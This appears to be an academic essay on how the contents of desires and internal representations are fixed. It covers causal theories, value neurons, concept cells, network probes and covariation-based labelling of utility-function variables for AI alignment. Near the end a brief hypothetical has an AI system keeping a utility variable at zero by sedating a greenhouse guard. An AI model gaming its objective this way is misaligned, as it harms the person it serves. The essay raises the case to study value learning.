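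It may also be that nothing is fair in the sense she has in mind. Even then, v3 would covary with something, and the rule would label v3 with that, so the helper would not discover that the concept was empty.

These problems need not affect every term in her utility function. She may also value her friends' health or control over her own life, and the variables for these could have ordinary causes. For v3, however, the helper would also need a view about what fairness is, and she may still be working that out herself.

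## What desires and value signals are about

Causal theorists set out to explain the contents of desires as well as beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the object of a desire may not be its cause. People mostly want water when they have none. Let D be the brain state that is a person's desire for water. Heat, salty food and hours without a drink cause D, and water ends it. On the simplest causal theory, D would therefore mean *salty food or lack of water*, and a rule that looks for the strongest covariation would do no better. The object of a desire may also be a future event. When Fred goes to the kitchen for a drink, he wants something that may never happen, as Lockery and Stich point out in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (1989). That event can hardly have caused his desire.

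### Sharing symbols with beliefs

The language-of-thought hypothesis offers a simple solution. On Fodor's picture, the belief that there is water nearby and the desire for water contain the same symbol, "W". The symbol gets its content from encounters with water and has the same content in the desire. One state is a belief and the other a desire because of the part each plays in producing action. This account also covers desires for things that never happen, as long as the symbols for them have parts with ordinary causes, as a symbol for unicorns might.

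But thirst is also a cause of "W", which is a problem for theories based on probability. Suppose water is in view in 10% of a person's moments, she is thirsty with no water in view in another 10%, and "W" occurs in all of these moments and no others. Then P(water | "W") is only 0.5, while the probability, given "W", that water is in view or she is thirsty is 1. Rupert's success rates have a similar problem if dehydration is a natural kind, since dehydration may make her think of water more reliably than water does. A theorist could count only the occurrences of "W" in perception and belief, but would have to identify those occurrences without relying on their contents.

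Fodor's own condition does better. Thirst presumably leads to "W", rather than to her symbol for dogs, because she has learned that water relieves it, so thirst's link to "W" seems to depend on water's link to "W". This dependence is less obvious in an animal that looks for water by instinct, and that animal may have no beliefs that could give its thirst content.

### What a hungry animal learns from

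Dretske's 1988 theory suits simple animals better. The rat that learned to press a bar while a light was on would not have learned this if it had not been hungry. Dretske took a desire to be a state that makes an animal receptive to a certain *reinforcer*, an outcome that makes the animal more likely to repeat whatever led to it. The desire is for that reinforcer. Hunger is a desire for food because food reinforces what a rat does while it is hungry, which can be true even when no food is present.

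The problem of wrong causes also arises for reinforcers. Besides food, a hungry rat will work for saccharin, which is sweet but does not nourish it, and for electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. Food itself reinforces behaviour partly through its taste. The theory needs a reason to say that hunger is for food, rather than for food-or-saccharin, a sweet taste or a burst of dopamine.

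Timothy Schroeder's later version of the theory deals with some of these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. An electrode in the reward system drives learning without any representation, so the rat need not desire the current. But the representation of food must get its content in some other way, which brings back the idea of borrowing. With Schroeder's theory, we can tell which of an animal's symbols stand for things it wants, if we already know what the symbols stand for. The theory also implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn. *Desire* predicts that most people will find this outlandish.

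Dretske's theory in *Explaining Behavior* may also fail to explain much of what people do. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that even if the theory accounts for single pieces of behaviour, it has trouble with long sequences whose parts make sense only as steps towards a goal. For example, someone who renews a passport, books a flight and packs a bag for their first holiday has had no earlier holiday that could have reinforced these actions.

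### Responding to what would be good

Stampe suggested a way to give desires ordinary causes again. He compared desire to perception, holding that to want something is for it to appear good. When a dehydrated person wants water, there may be no water near her, but "D" can be a response to the fact that water would be good for her. On this view, desires can also be mistaken. Sea water may appear good to a thirsty sailor, although drinking it would dehydrate him further.

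Stampe distinguished something's seeming good from the belief that it is good. I can consistently say that a visit to the dentist would be good although it does not seem good to me. But on his view I cannot consistently say that I want to go although going does not seem good to me. The encyclopedia notes that animals raise a difficulty, since rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

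A more serious problem for a theory of content is that the cause of a desire does not determine its object. The state of her body that makes water good for her also makes soup, melon and a saline drip good for her. If she wants water and not a drip, something else must explain why water in particular appears good. Stampe may be right about what a desire is, but he assumes that the desire already has an object.

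### Ending the desire

Bertrand Russell proposed in 1921 that the object of a desire is whatever ends it. But a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, though neither is what was desired. *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006) uses these cases to introduce Jamie Whyte's improvement, which adds reinforcement to Russell's idea. Roughly, an outcome G is the object of a desire D if D causes some action, the action brings about G, G makes D stop, and D's stopping makes D more likely to cause the same action in future. Sour milk fails this test because drinking it doesn't make people more likely to drink it again.

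Whyte's proposal belongs to *success semantics*, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. On this approach, a belief is true exactly when the actions it leads to would fulfil the agent's desires. The account is circular unless some desires get their contents independently of beliefs, and Whyte's test was meant to supply those contents.

Whyte's account of desire has trouble with look-alikes. Suppose a person wants real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but cannot tell them from imitations. The imitations would end her desire and lead her to return to the same shop. Whyte replied that only outcomes that would still satisfy her if her perception improved should count toward what her desire is about. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we cannot say what would be an improvement without assuming what the person wants. Being able to detect imitation cherries seems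 relevant, while being able to tell one electron from another does not, obviously because she wants cherries.

Intermediate links also pose a problem for Whyte's test, which needs the outcome that makes a desire stop to be the one that makes it come true. Thirst fades within minutes of drinking, before the body has absorbed most of the water, so a wet mouth and throat help to end it. The test gives no clear reason to say that thirst is a desire for *water* rather than *a wet throat*. A desire can also come true without ending, as when a friend slips cherries into the bag of someone who wants them and she never finds out. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that there are several distinct concepts of satisfaction.

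Some desires can't end in the required way. A man who wants to be cremated, for example, won't be alive to learn from it. For such cases, Whyte proposed starting from the basic desires. Their contents would give the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them to cause actions, and those beliefs would then give the contents of further desires.

Chandler argues that the procedure fails at its first step. Suppose we know only that one desire is for water, and we want to find the content of a belief that helps to cause drinking. According to Whyte's principle, the belief's truth condition is the condition that would make actions succeed for *any* desire it combines with. If the belief combines with other desires, we need to know their contents first, and if it doesn't, it can't help us find them. A defender could try to find all the contents at once, as one solves simultaneous equations,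 but would have to show that only one assignment fits. Chandler also doubts the principle for the remaining desires, since actions based on true beliefs have many effects that nobody wanted, such as the wear on a buyer's shoes during a successful trip to buy water.

Papineau and Millikan give desires the function of producing certain results, which excludes some of these side effects. This also answers an objection Stampe raised to the view that people want whatever they are disposed to do. A nervous tennis player may serve in the very way she believes will produce a double fault. She doesn't want the double fault, and producing one is not the function of her belief. But thirst helped our ancestors find water, stay hydrated and survive. The theory still has to say which of these is the function of thirst, which is the same problem it had with the frog.

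### Neurons that track value

If the object of a desire is hard to find from its causes and effects, neuroscientists might hope to find it in the brain. The *orbitofrontal cortex*, an area just above the eyes, seems a promising place to look. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons there fired in step with the value monkeys placed on juices. WashU Medicine describes this finding as the first concrete evidence that brains calculate and compare such values.

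The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple, grape is worth three times as much to it. Some cells fired in proportion to the value of one juice on offer, others in proportion to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group according to which juice it chose. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) also reports that some cells respond the same way to an offer whatever the alternative is.

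However, the value that a given firing rate stands for depends on the range of values available. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how these cells adjust to that range. Suppose a cell fires between 5 and 25 times a second. Each unit of value adds 10 spikes a second if the offers range in value from 0 to 2, but only 2 spikes if they range from 0 to 10. A rate of 15 then means a value of 1 in the first setting and 5 in the second. The monkeys' preferences stay the same when the range changes, so the rest of the decision circuit must somehow correct for the adjustment.

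In 2020, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues used this adjustment as an experimental tool in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*. Cells for different juices lie mixed together, so an electrode cannot stimulate only those for one juice. But suppose a weak current adds 2 spikes a second to every nearby cell. This amounts to an extra 0.2 units of value for the juice with the narrow range and a whole unit for the juice with the wide range. The current should therefore bias choices towards the juice with the wider range. In 97 sessions with two monkeys, at 50 microamperes, the bias was strongly correlated with the difference in range, as the researchers had predicted.

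They also used currents of at least 100 microamperes to disrupt the cells, again in two monkeys (one took part in both experiments, so there were three in all). When the juices were offered one after the other, stimulation during the first offer pushed choices towards the second juice in 29 sessions. In another 25 sessions, stimulation during the second offer pushed choices towards the first juice and also made them more erratic.

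### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that such findings do not show that the brain represents economic value, meaning a single number for each option on a scale that allows direct comparison of food, water and leisure. People can choose without such a number, as when someone looking for a flat compares rents first and looks at size only if the rents are equal.

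An animal might also learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv illustrate this with four actions that lead to different amounts of juice. The learner strengthens actions that turn out better than expected and weakens those that turn out worse:

| Drops of juice from the action | Strength of the action during learning | Strength after learning |
|---|---|---|
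| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The two best actions are worth the same but have very different strengths, so the strengths are not values. But during learning, the strengths correlate with the amount of juice at 0.67. An experimenter who found neurons with these strengths could easily mistake them for value cells.

Some human behaviour fits this kind of learning. In a study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. They later tended to prefer the less punishing option to the less rewarding one, even though that one was clearly worth more. They seem to have learned which option to pick in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

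Valuable things also attract attention, prompt more vigorous movements and set off learning, and each of these affects firing in the regions that supposedly encode value. In some recordings, a cell responded weakly to an offer when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, which looks more like a signal of preference than of value. Some cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. With only three or four options, cells that only distinguished the options would produce this pattern by chance.

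Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the cells encode value, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this. They also say that no experiment could fully separate value from preference, because we measure value only through preferences. But if nothing could distinguish a value cell from a preference cell, nobody could show that these cells do not encode value either.

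### Replies and newer evidence

Defenders can answer some of the alternatives. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares two regions in the same monkeys when the eye movements needed to choose varied in effort. Orbitofrontal cells encoded the value of offers, taking this effort into account, but did not encode the movement itself. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex did. The orbitofrontal signals also cannot be only about the identity of a juice. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, orbitofrontal responses to an odour weaken once an animal has drunk its fill of the juice that goes with it, although the juice is the same.

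Recordings from the amygdala, a region deeper in the brain, come closer to a test of a single scale. Expected utility theory implies that if a monkey prefers a large drink to a small one and a small one to none, some gamble between the large drink and nothing should be exactly as good to it as the small drink for certain. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, found such points of indifference in two macaques. When the monkeys saw cues for the options but had no choice to make, amygdala neurons responded equally to options that the monkeys found equally good, which would be hard to attribute to a planned action.

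Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, found a different result in two monkeys that chose between drinks varying in sweetness and probability of delivery, with a separate coloured bar for each feature. Of 322 neurons, only about 10% at any time encoded both features of the chosen drink in the way an overall value would require, while 20 to 30% encoded a single feature. Responses also depended on where the monkey looked. On average, firing rose with the value of the bar it was looking at and fell with the value of the matching bar for the other drink. This pattern reversed about 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked across to that other bar, so a label such as *sweetness of the left-hand drink* would be correct for only some of its glances.

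Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, takes this to mean that the brain compares features before it evaluates options, and adds that researchers have now found value signals in nearly every part of the brain. That interpretation may go too far. In the stimulation experiments, a single set of coloured squares showed both the kind and amount of juice, so a monkey could hardly look at one without the other, and the two tasks may call for different strategies. Perkins and Rich's monkeys also took both features into account when they chose, so their brains must have combined the information somewhere.

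Experiments that silence the orbitofrontal cortex are not decisive either. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, disrupted choices by inactivating the lateral part of the orbital cortex, whereas *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports no effect from inactivating the medial part. There is good evidence for signals that track value, but it is still open whether the orbitofrontal cortex holds one common scale that the brain generally uses to choose.

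### How much and what

The stimulation experiments show that orbitofrontal firing affects choice, which no correlation could establish. They do not by themselves show what the firing is about. Extra spikes might make a monkey choose a juice because they represent it as more valuable or as sweeter, or because they draw attention to it. On theories such as Millikan's and Shea's, the use of a signal helps to fix its content, so the experiments do bear on the question. But on these theories content also depends on which correlation explains the animal's success, and the experiments do not identify that correlation.

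Even a perfect value signal would leave most of a desire's content unexplained. If an animal valued one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice, a cell that tracked the value of the chosen juice would fire equally for both. A common scale can compare different goods only by leaving out what they are. Because such a cell signals only how much the animal values something, other states must carry the information about what it values.

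What a concept represents and the value attached to it can change separately. Sotala (2016) suggests in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that human values are concepts to which the brain has attached a good or bad feeling. Someone attacked on a certain street may come to dread it, but her concept is still of that street. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they lack salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that condition. They presumably still represent the same salt, but with a different value.

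A utility function uses variables to describe an outcome and a number to measure how much that outcome is valued. Value neurons could at best supply the number. Recordings of cells that track the value of a particular juice don't settle what is being valued, because the cells respond before the monkey has tasted anything, when it has seen only coloured squares on a screen. If yellow squares stand for lemon drink, the firing covaries with the squares, the drink to come and its expected taste. A researcher who labels the cell *value of lemon drink* has chosen among these on grounds other than the recording.

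## Labels given by covariation in brains and artificial networks

Recordings do not settle what a value cell is about, but neuroscientists still need names for the cells they study. They usually show an animal or a patient many things and name each cell after whatever made it fire. In effect, they apply the simplest causal theory but consider only the causes they had time to test.

### Tuning curves and decoders

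A *tuning curve* is a graph of how strongly a cell fires for each value of some property. Suppose a cell in the visual cortex fires 20 times a second when a person sees a vertical bar, 12 times when the bar leans 20 degrees to either side, and twice when it is horizontal. The curve peaks at vertical, so researchers would probably say that the cell represents vertical bars. A *decoder* estimates the bar's angle from the firing. A rate of 12 could mean the bar leans either way, so decoders usually combine many cells whose curves peak at different angles. Tuning curves therefore measure dependence from thing to symbol, and decoders measure it from symbol to thing, which are the two directions that divided the probabilistic theories.

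In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast the gradual tuning curves common in the visual cortex with the responses of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. Some neurons there respond to very few things, which makes them look more like Fodor's symbols.

### Neurons that respond to one person

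Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and researchers can use these electrodes to record single neurons. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from 993 units in eight such patients, where a unit is one neuron or a few that the electrode cannot separate. In each session, patients saw about 90 pictures, six times each. Of the 132 units that responded to at least one picture, 51 responded to different views of the same person, animal, building or object. One of these units fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not significantly for any of the other 80 pictures.

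Eight of the 132 units responded both to a person or object and to its written name. One of them fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and the letters of her name. A face and a string of letters have no obvious visual pattern in common, so this counts against labelling the unit with any single pattern, though it does not rule out a long disjunction of patterns.

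Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Opera House. The response to the temple was a misrepresentation if the unit represented the Opera House, but not if it represented *Opera House or Baha'i Temple*. The researchers treated the two buildings as one because the patient had called both the Sydney Opera. That was sensible, but it relied on words whose meaning they already knew, which a naturalistic theory could not do. The electrode was also picking up several neurons, so different ones may have responded to the two buildings.

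Later tests often found that a neuron also responded to things its label left out. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in a television series. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, to her written and spoken name, and, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

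Kudrow's picture may merely have reminded the patient of Aniston. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients learned to associate two unrelated things, and neurons that had responded to one began to respond to the other. If the new picture triggered the response by reminding patients of the old one, the response should have taken longer. In about half of the cases there was no detectable delay, which suggests that what the neuron responded to had changed. A label that was correct before the learning might therefore be wrong afterwards.

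It is also possible that some of these neurons respond to how people look. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, recorded 3,581 neurons in 19 patients across four experiments. In one experiment, 12 patients saw 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 neurons that were active enough to analyse, 155 responded selectively to particular people, but 102 of these responded to more than one. The researchers used a face-recognition network to arrange the photographs by appearance alone. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the celebrities that each neuron responded to all fell within one region of this arrangement, because they shared features such as skin tone or eye shape. If the photographs had included only one celebrity from that region, the neuron would have seemed to represent that person.

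Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that Cao's team showed each photograph only once and set a low threshold for a response, so many responses may be false positives. This worry is reasonable, since about 79 of 1,577 neurons would pass the team's first statistical test by chance. But chance would not explain the team's further finding that a neuron's region predicted its response to new faces. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that people who look alike may be connected in the patient's memory. Their own example is a neuron that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who hardly look alike but both acted in *Rocky* films. It did not respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

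In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether neurons chosen for responding to a picture also respond to the name of what it shows. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, and 314 responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name, so for most of the 314 the evidence supported a label such as *this picture* better than *this person*. The patients then learned a story built around the pictures and recalled it in order. While a patient was recalling an item, neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that responded to its picture fired more in the five seconds before the picture appeared on the screen. These neurons fire for thoughts of a thing as well as for the sight of it, so they have the robustness that Fodor thought a symbol needs.

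Labels that name a person or place, regardless of context, held up well. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) describes patients who learned two different stories about the same person or place. If a neuron's content were *this person in this story*, its response should have changed from one story to the other. Among neurons that had responded to a person or place beforehand, 97% showed no such change while patients learned the stories, and none changed during recall. From all the neurons together, the researchers could decode which person or place a story was about, but not which story it was. The brain must represent the context somewhere, and *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate groups of neurons carry content and context and work together when people remember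 an item in its context.

### What a decoder can read and what the brain uses

A successful decoder shows that an experimenter can work out from certain cells whether a dog is present, but not that the rest of the brain does so. A powerful enough decoder could also detect dogs from activity in the retina, but few people would say that retinal cells represent dogs. The philosopher William Ramsey made a similar point about selective responses, as Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) report in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* Skin darkens in the sun, so one could estimate from a person's tan how sunny the past month was, but the tan does not represent the weather.

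The philosopher Frances Egan goes further and treats such labels as an "informal gloss" on an explanation that does not need them. On her view, as Ramstead and colleagues describe it, the explanatory content is mathematical. Suppose a cell's firing depends on how much brighter the middle of a small patch is than its surroundings. The cell would calculate this difference in any environment. We call the cell an edge detector because, where we live, sharp differences in brightness usually come from the edges of objects. The label helps us see what the calculation is useful for.

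This seems right for cells whose calculation we can write down. It is less helpful for the Halle Berry neuron, because no comparable formula explains why a drawing, a costume and a name all make it fire. Ramstead and colleagues themselves argue that even the mathematical view, if pursued far enough, lets us speak of states as being about things.

Finding out what the brain uses requires an intervention. Electrical currents have biased monkeys' choices between juices, but they were too coarse to test the label given to a single cell.

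### Probes and interventions in artificial networks

An artificial neural network computes numbers, called *activations*, in successive layers, with each layer's activations depending on those before it. Researchers can read any activation, change it and run the network again on the same input. They can therefore measure how the output would differ if an activation were different, whereas Fodor had to compare imaginary worlds.

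A *probe*, the counterpart of a decoder, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a network's input from the network's activations alone, and then test on new inputs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to predict how the lists continue, without being given a board or the rules. Yet probes could predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

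But the activations might have recorded only the moves. A probe that learned the rules during its own training could have worked out the board from those moves, even if the model never did. To check, researchers can alter the activations the probe relies on so that it reads a black square as white. If the model then predicts moves that would be legal on the altered board, the model itself was using the information about the board.

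In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns these methods into a test with three conditions that a set of activations should meet if it represents a property.

The *information* condition requires the activations to carry information about the property. If Z is the property and h the activations, a probe gives a lower limit on their average mutual information:

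I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations, and L is the probe's average loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Suppose half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe that predicts whether a subject is singular or plural has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

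The *use* condition requires the network to use this information in its task. Harding considers the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If researchers erase the information about singular and plural and BERT then assigns the two verbs about the same probability, it was using that information. The same activations also carry information about sentence structure, which the erasure must leave intact. No one knows exactly how the later layers extract information from the activations, so Harding requires the erasure to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers.

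The *misrepresentation* condition requires that the activations can be wrong. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if its internal state can represent a noun as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

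Harding's use condition excludes the tan and probably the retina, but the three conditions do not solve the disjunction problem by themselves. A probe for dog-or-fox may succeed wherever a probe for dogs does, and erasing one property may erase the other. The task makes the response to a fox wrong, and Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, much as a thermometer's makers decide what it measures. This is a reasonable way to study a network that people built for a purpose, but it would be harder to justify for a person's brain.

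### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers can also test a whole set of labels at once by asking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

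To find this variable in a language model, they trained an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the model's activations into a new set of variables. They took the part that supposedly recorded the giver's position, replaced it with the same part from a run on another sentence, and converted the result back into activations. If the label is right, the model should answer as the algorithm would after the same swap. Their score was the proportion of swaps for which it did.

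With a complex enough alignment map, the score was almost perfect for a model with 410 million parameters at every stage of its training. It was also perfect for models of all sizes before training, when their connections were random and they could not do the task. Evidently, much of the score came from the map rather than the model.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that this is possible in general. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that each layer has some state that leads to each output. They also assume that the network has enough neurons, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables, and that it gives the right answers in normal use. Any such network matches any algorithm for the task if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, each state identifies the input, so the map can compute the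 correct value of the algorithm's variable from that state. After a swap, the map can pick out a state that makes the network give the required answer. Philosophers have used a similar argument to claim that a waterfall can be interpreted as performing a computation.

Restricting the maps to *linear* ones removes this result. A linear map can rotate the axes along which we measure the activations, but cannot bend or fold the space they lie in. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability to do the task. Like Rupert's list of natural kinds, the restriction excludes contrived candidates before the comparison begins. It also needs its own defence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that store sequences clearly non-linearly,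 though it identifies no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Neuroscientists usually rely on linear maps too, and the same paper reports that some critics find them too permissive and others too restrictive.

Testing on new data can also expose a contrived map. When Sutter's team tested a complex map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, it scored poorly. The map had apparently learned something about particular names rather than where the model keeps track of the giver. Requiring labels to work on new cases would exclude maps like this one. The researchers do not claim that it would exclude every bad map, though, and some of their complex maps did work on unseen examples with familiar names.

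### Whether language models' states are about the world

Even a label that passes all these tests might describe only a feature of a text. A state that tracks the subject of a sentence about dogs need not be about dogs. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by more symbols.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions of the main naturalistic theories because their states carry information about the world, affect their outputs and result from training, which selects useful states much as evolution does. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) are more sceptical of arguments from covariation, which they say cannot solve the disjunction problem. They criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, on which large models come to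 treat the same inputs as similar because they all approximate one underlying reality. They report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that chance correlations multiply as models grow. When that team controlled for this, many of the apparent similarities between models disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

Landau and Keren are right that covariation is not enough. The distality problem is especially hard for a model trained only on text, because dogs affect it only through what people write, so its states will tend to covary more closely with words about dogs than with dogs. Conceptual role semantics is one alternative, but, as Harding points out, roles inside the model could not by themselves connect it with anything outside.

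Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, appeal to functions and causal history instead. They argue that some language models have states about the world, particularly models trained further on human ratings of their answers, since such training gives them the right causal and historical relations to things outside the text. They do not claim that the models understand anything. They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for such states, so a model trained on images might lack content that a text-only model has.

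Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also appeal to history, for an imaginary network that scores loan applicants. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films. This history fits the label *what a human assessor would have said* at least as well as *the applicant's creditworthiness*, which is the natural reading of a score of 550. If the assessors were prejudiced against people from one district, a low score for a reliable borrower who lives there would be false as a claim about creditworthiness but true as a claim about what an assessor would have said. The same question arises with human ratings of a language model's answers, because raters reward the answers they believe, whether or not these are true.

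## Labelling the terms of a utility function by covariation

Suppose that neuroscientists have a complete causal model of a person's brain and surroundings, and have inferred her utility function from it. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, which sets out a goal for an ethical AI, assumes a similar model and unlimited computing power. The person guards a greenhouse at night, and one term of her utility function is −1,000 × v, where v is 1 on nights when a certain group of her neurons fires and 0 on other nights. An AI system could keep v at 0 by sedating her, but that is presumably not what she wants. To help her, it needs to know which condition in the world v stands for.

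The scientists could look for that condition by covariation, in four steps:

1. Choose the internal variables that need labels.
2. List the conditions in the world that could serve as labels.
3. Measure how strongly each variable depends on each condition, over some range of circumstances.
4. Give each variable the label that scores highest, and put that condition into the utility function in place of the variable.

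Usher's and Rupert's theories fit this recipe, with different lists and measures. Even the first step involves a choice, because the quantity that best predicts what the guard does might be one that only the scientists compute, from thousands of neurons, with nothing in her brain that corresponds to it.

### Armstrong's proposal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher who wants to construct utility functions from people's preferences, proposed a version of the recipe in 2018. According to *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, an internal variable "X" is a symbol for a condition C in a set of environments E if and only if knowing "X" lets one predict C well within E. Predicting well could mean high mutual information, I("X"; C), or low remaining uncertainty, H(C | "X").

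Armstrong's definition includes the set of environments E because people tend to argue by example about whether a machine understands something. One side describes a situation in which the machine's variable matches the world, and the other describes one in which it doesn't. Both can be right under this definition, because "X" can be a symbol for C in one set of environments and not in another. Stampe needed to say which conditions were normal, but Armstrong doesn't single out any set as correct.

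Armstrong's first example is a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output might stand for *cat* or for *black*. If half of the pictures show cats, each label shares 1 bit with the output, and Armstrong holds that in this environment the question of which label is right has no real meaning. To distinguish the labels, we have to show the network a white cat or a black dog. If it then responds only to colour, and all four combinations are equally common, *black* still shares 1 bit with the output and *cat* shares none.

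Scientists with a causal model of the network could calculate how it would respond to a white cat without waiting for one. Fodor used the same kind of counterfactual against Dretske's appeal to a learning period when he asked what a fox would have caused during that period. So it seems wrong to say that the question has no meaning during training, because the network is already disposed to respond to colour, even if no picture has revealed this.

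Armstrong's second example is a thermostat, which the computer scientist John McCarthy credited with beliefs about temperature and the philosopher John Searle did not. In a laboratory, its internal variable tracks the temperature of the room almost perfectly. In an ordinary house, somebody might leave the thermometer in the sun or replace its connecting wire. The variable then still tracks the current in the wire but no longer the temperature of the room, so Armstrong concludes that it really measures current. A person trying to report the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. A clever enough adversary could deceive her too, but her estimate matches the temperature in many more environments than the thermostat's variable does.

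In March 2019 Armstrong replaced his thermostat example with a greenhouse example, because people are better at detecting one another than at judging temperature. An alarm on the greenhouse door misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and it goes off when the wind blows the door open. A heat-sensing camera misses anyone who paints over its lens, and a bear might set it off. A guard is harder to fool into missing a burglar or raising a false alarm. A resourceful person with plenty of time and money would be harder still to fool, and a superintelligent robot hardest of all, though even the robot would be wrong in some extremely complicated environments. The sets of environments in which these detectors are right overlap without one containing another. For example, the door alarm would catch a burglar who paints over the camera and then walks in through the door, but the camera would not.

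Armstrong thinks the door alarm's variable means something much closer to *circuit broken* than to *intruder*, because the state of the circuit predicts the variable better than the presence of an intruder does. But the same reasoning applies to the guard. If people affect her symbol only through what she sees and hears, then by the data-processing inequality her sensory input shares at least as much information with the symbol as intruders do, in every set of environments. The range of environments in which she is reliable therefore measures how good a detector she is, but it doesn't give her symbol a more distant content than the alarm's.

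One reader of *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* objected that the proposal starts from variables and so assumes what it should explain. A child understands cups by using them, long before she has a word for one, and the reader doubted that this understanding consists of anything like a variable. The objection is fair if the proposal is treated as an account of where meaning comes from, but it matters less to scientists who have already inferred a utility function over variables and only need to label those variables.

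### Labels that fit too well

Let "X" be the firing that makes v equal to 1. Suppose there is an intruder on 5% of nights and a mannequin on 1%, never on the same night, and "X" occurs on all of these nights and no others. *Intruder* then shares 0.25 bits of information with "X", while *intruder or mannequin* shares 0.33 bits, which is all the information in "X". Armstrong saw this problem himself, writing that for any internal variable we can construct a condition that includes whatever might fool the guard, such as mannequins, gases that cause delusions and intruders disguised as tables.

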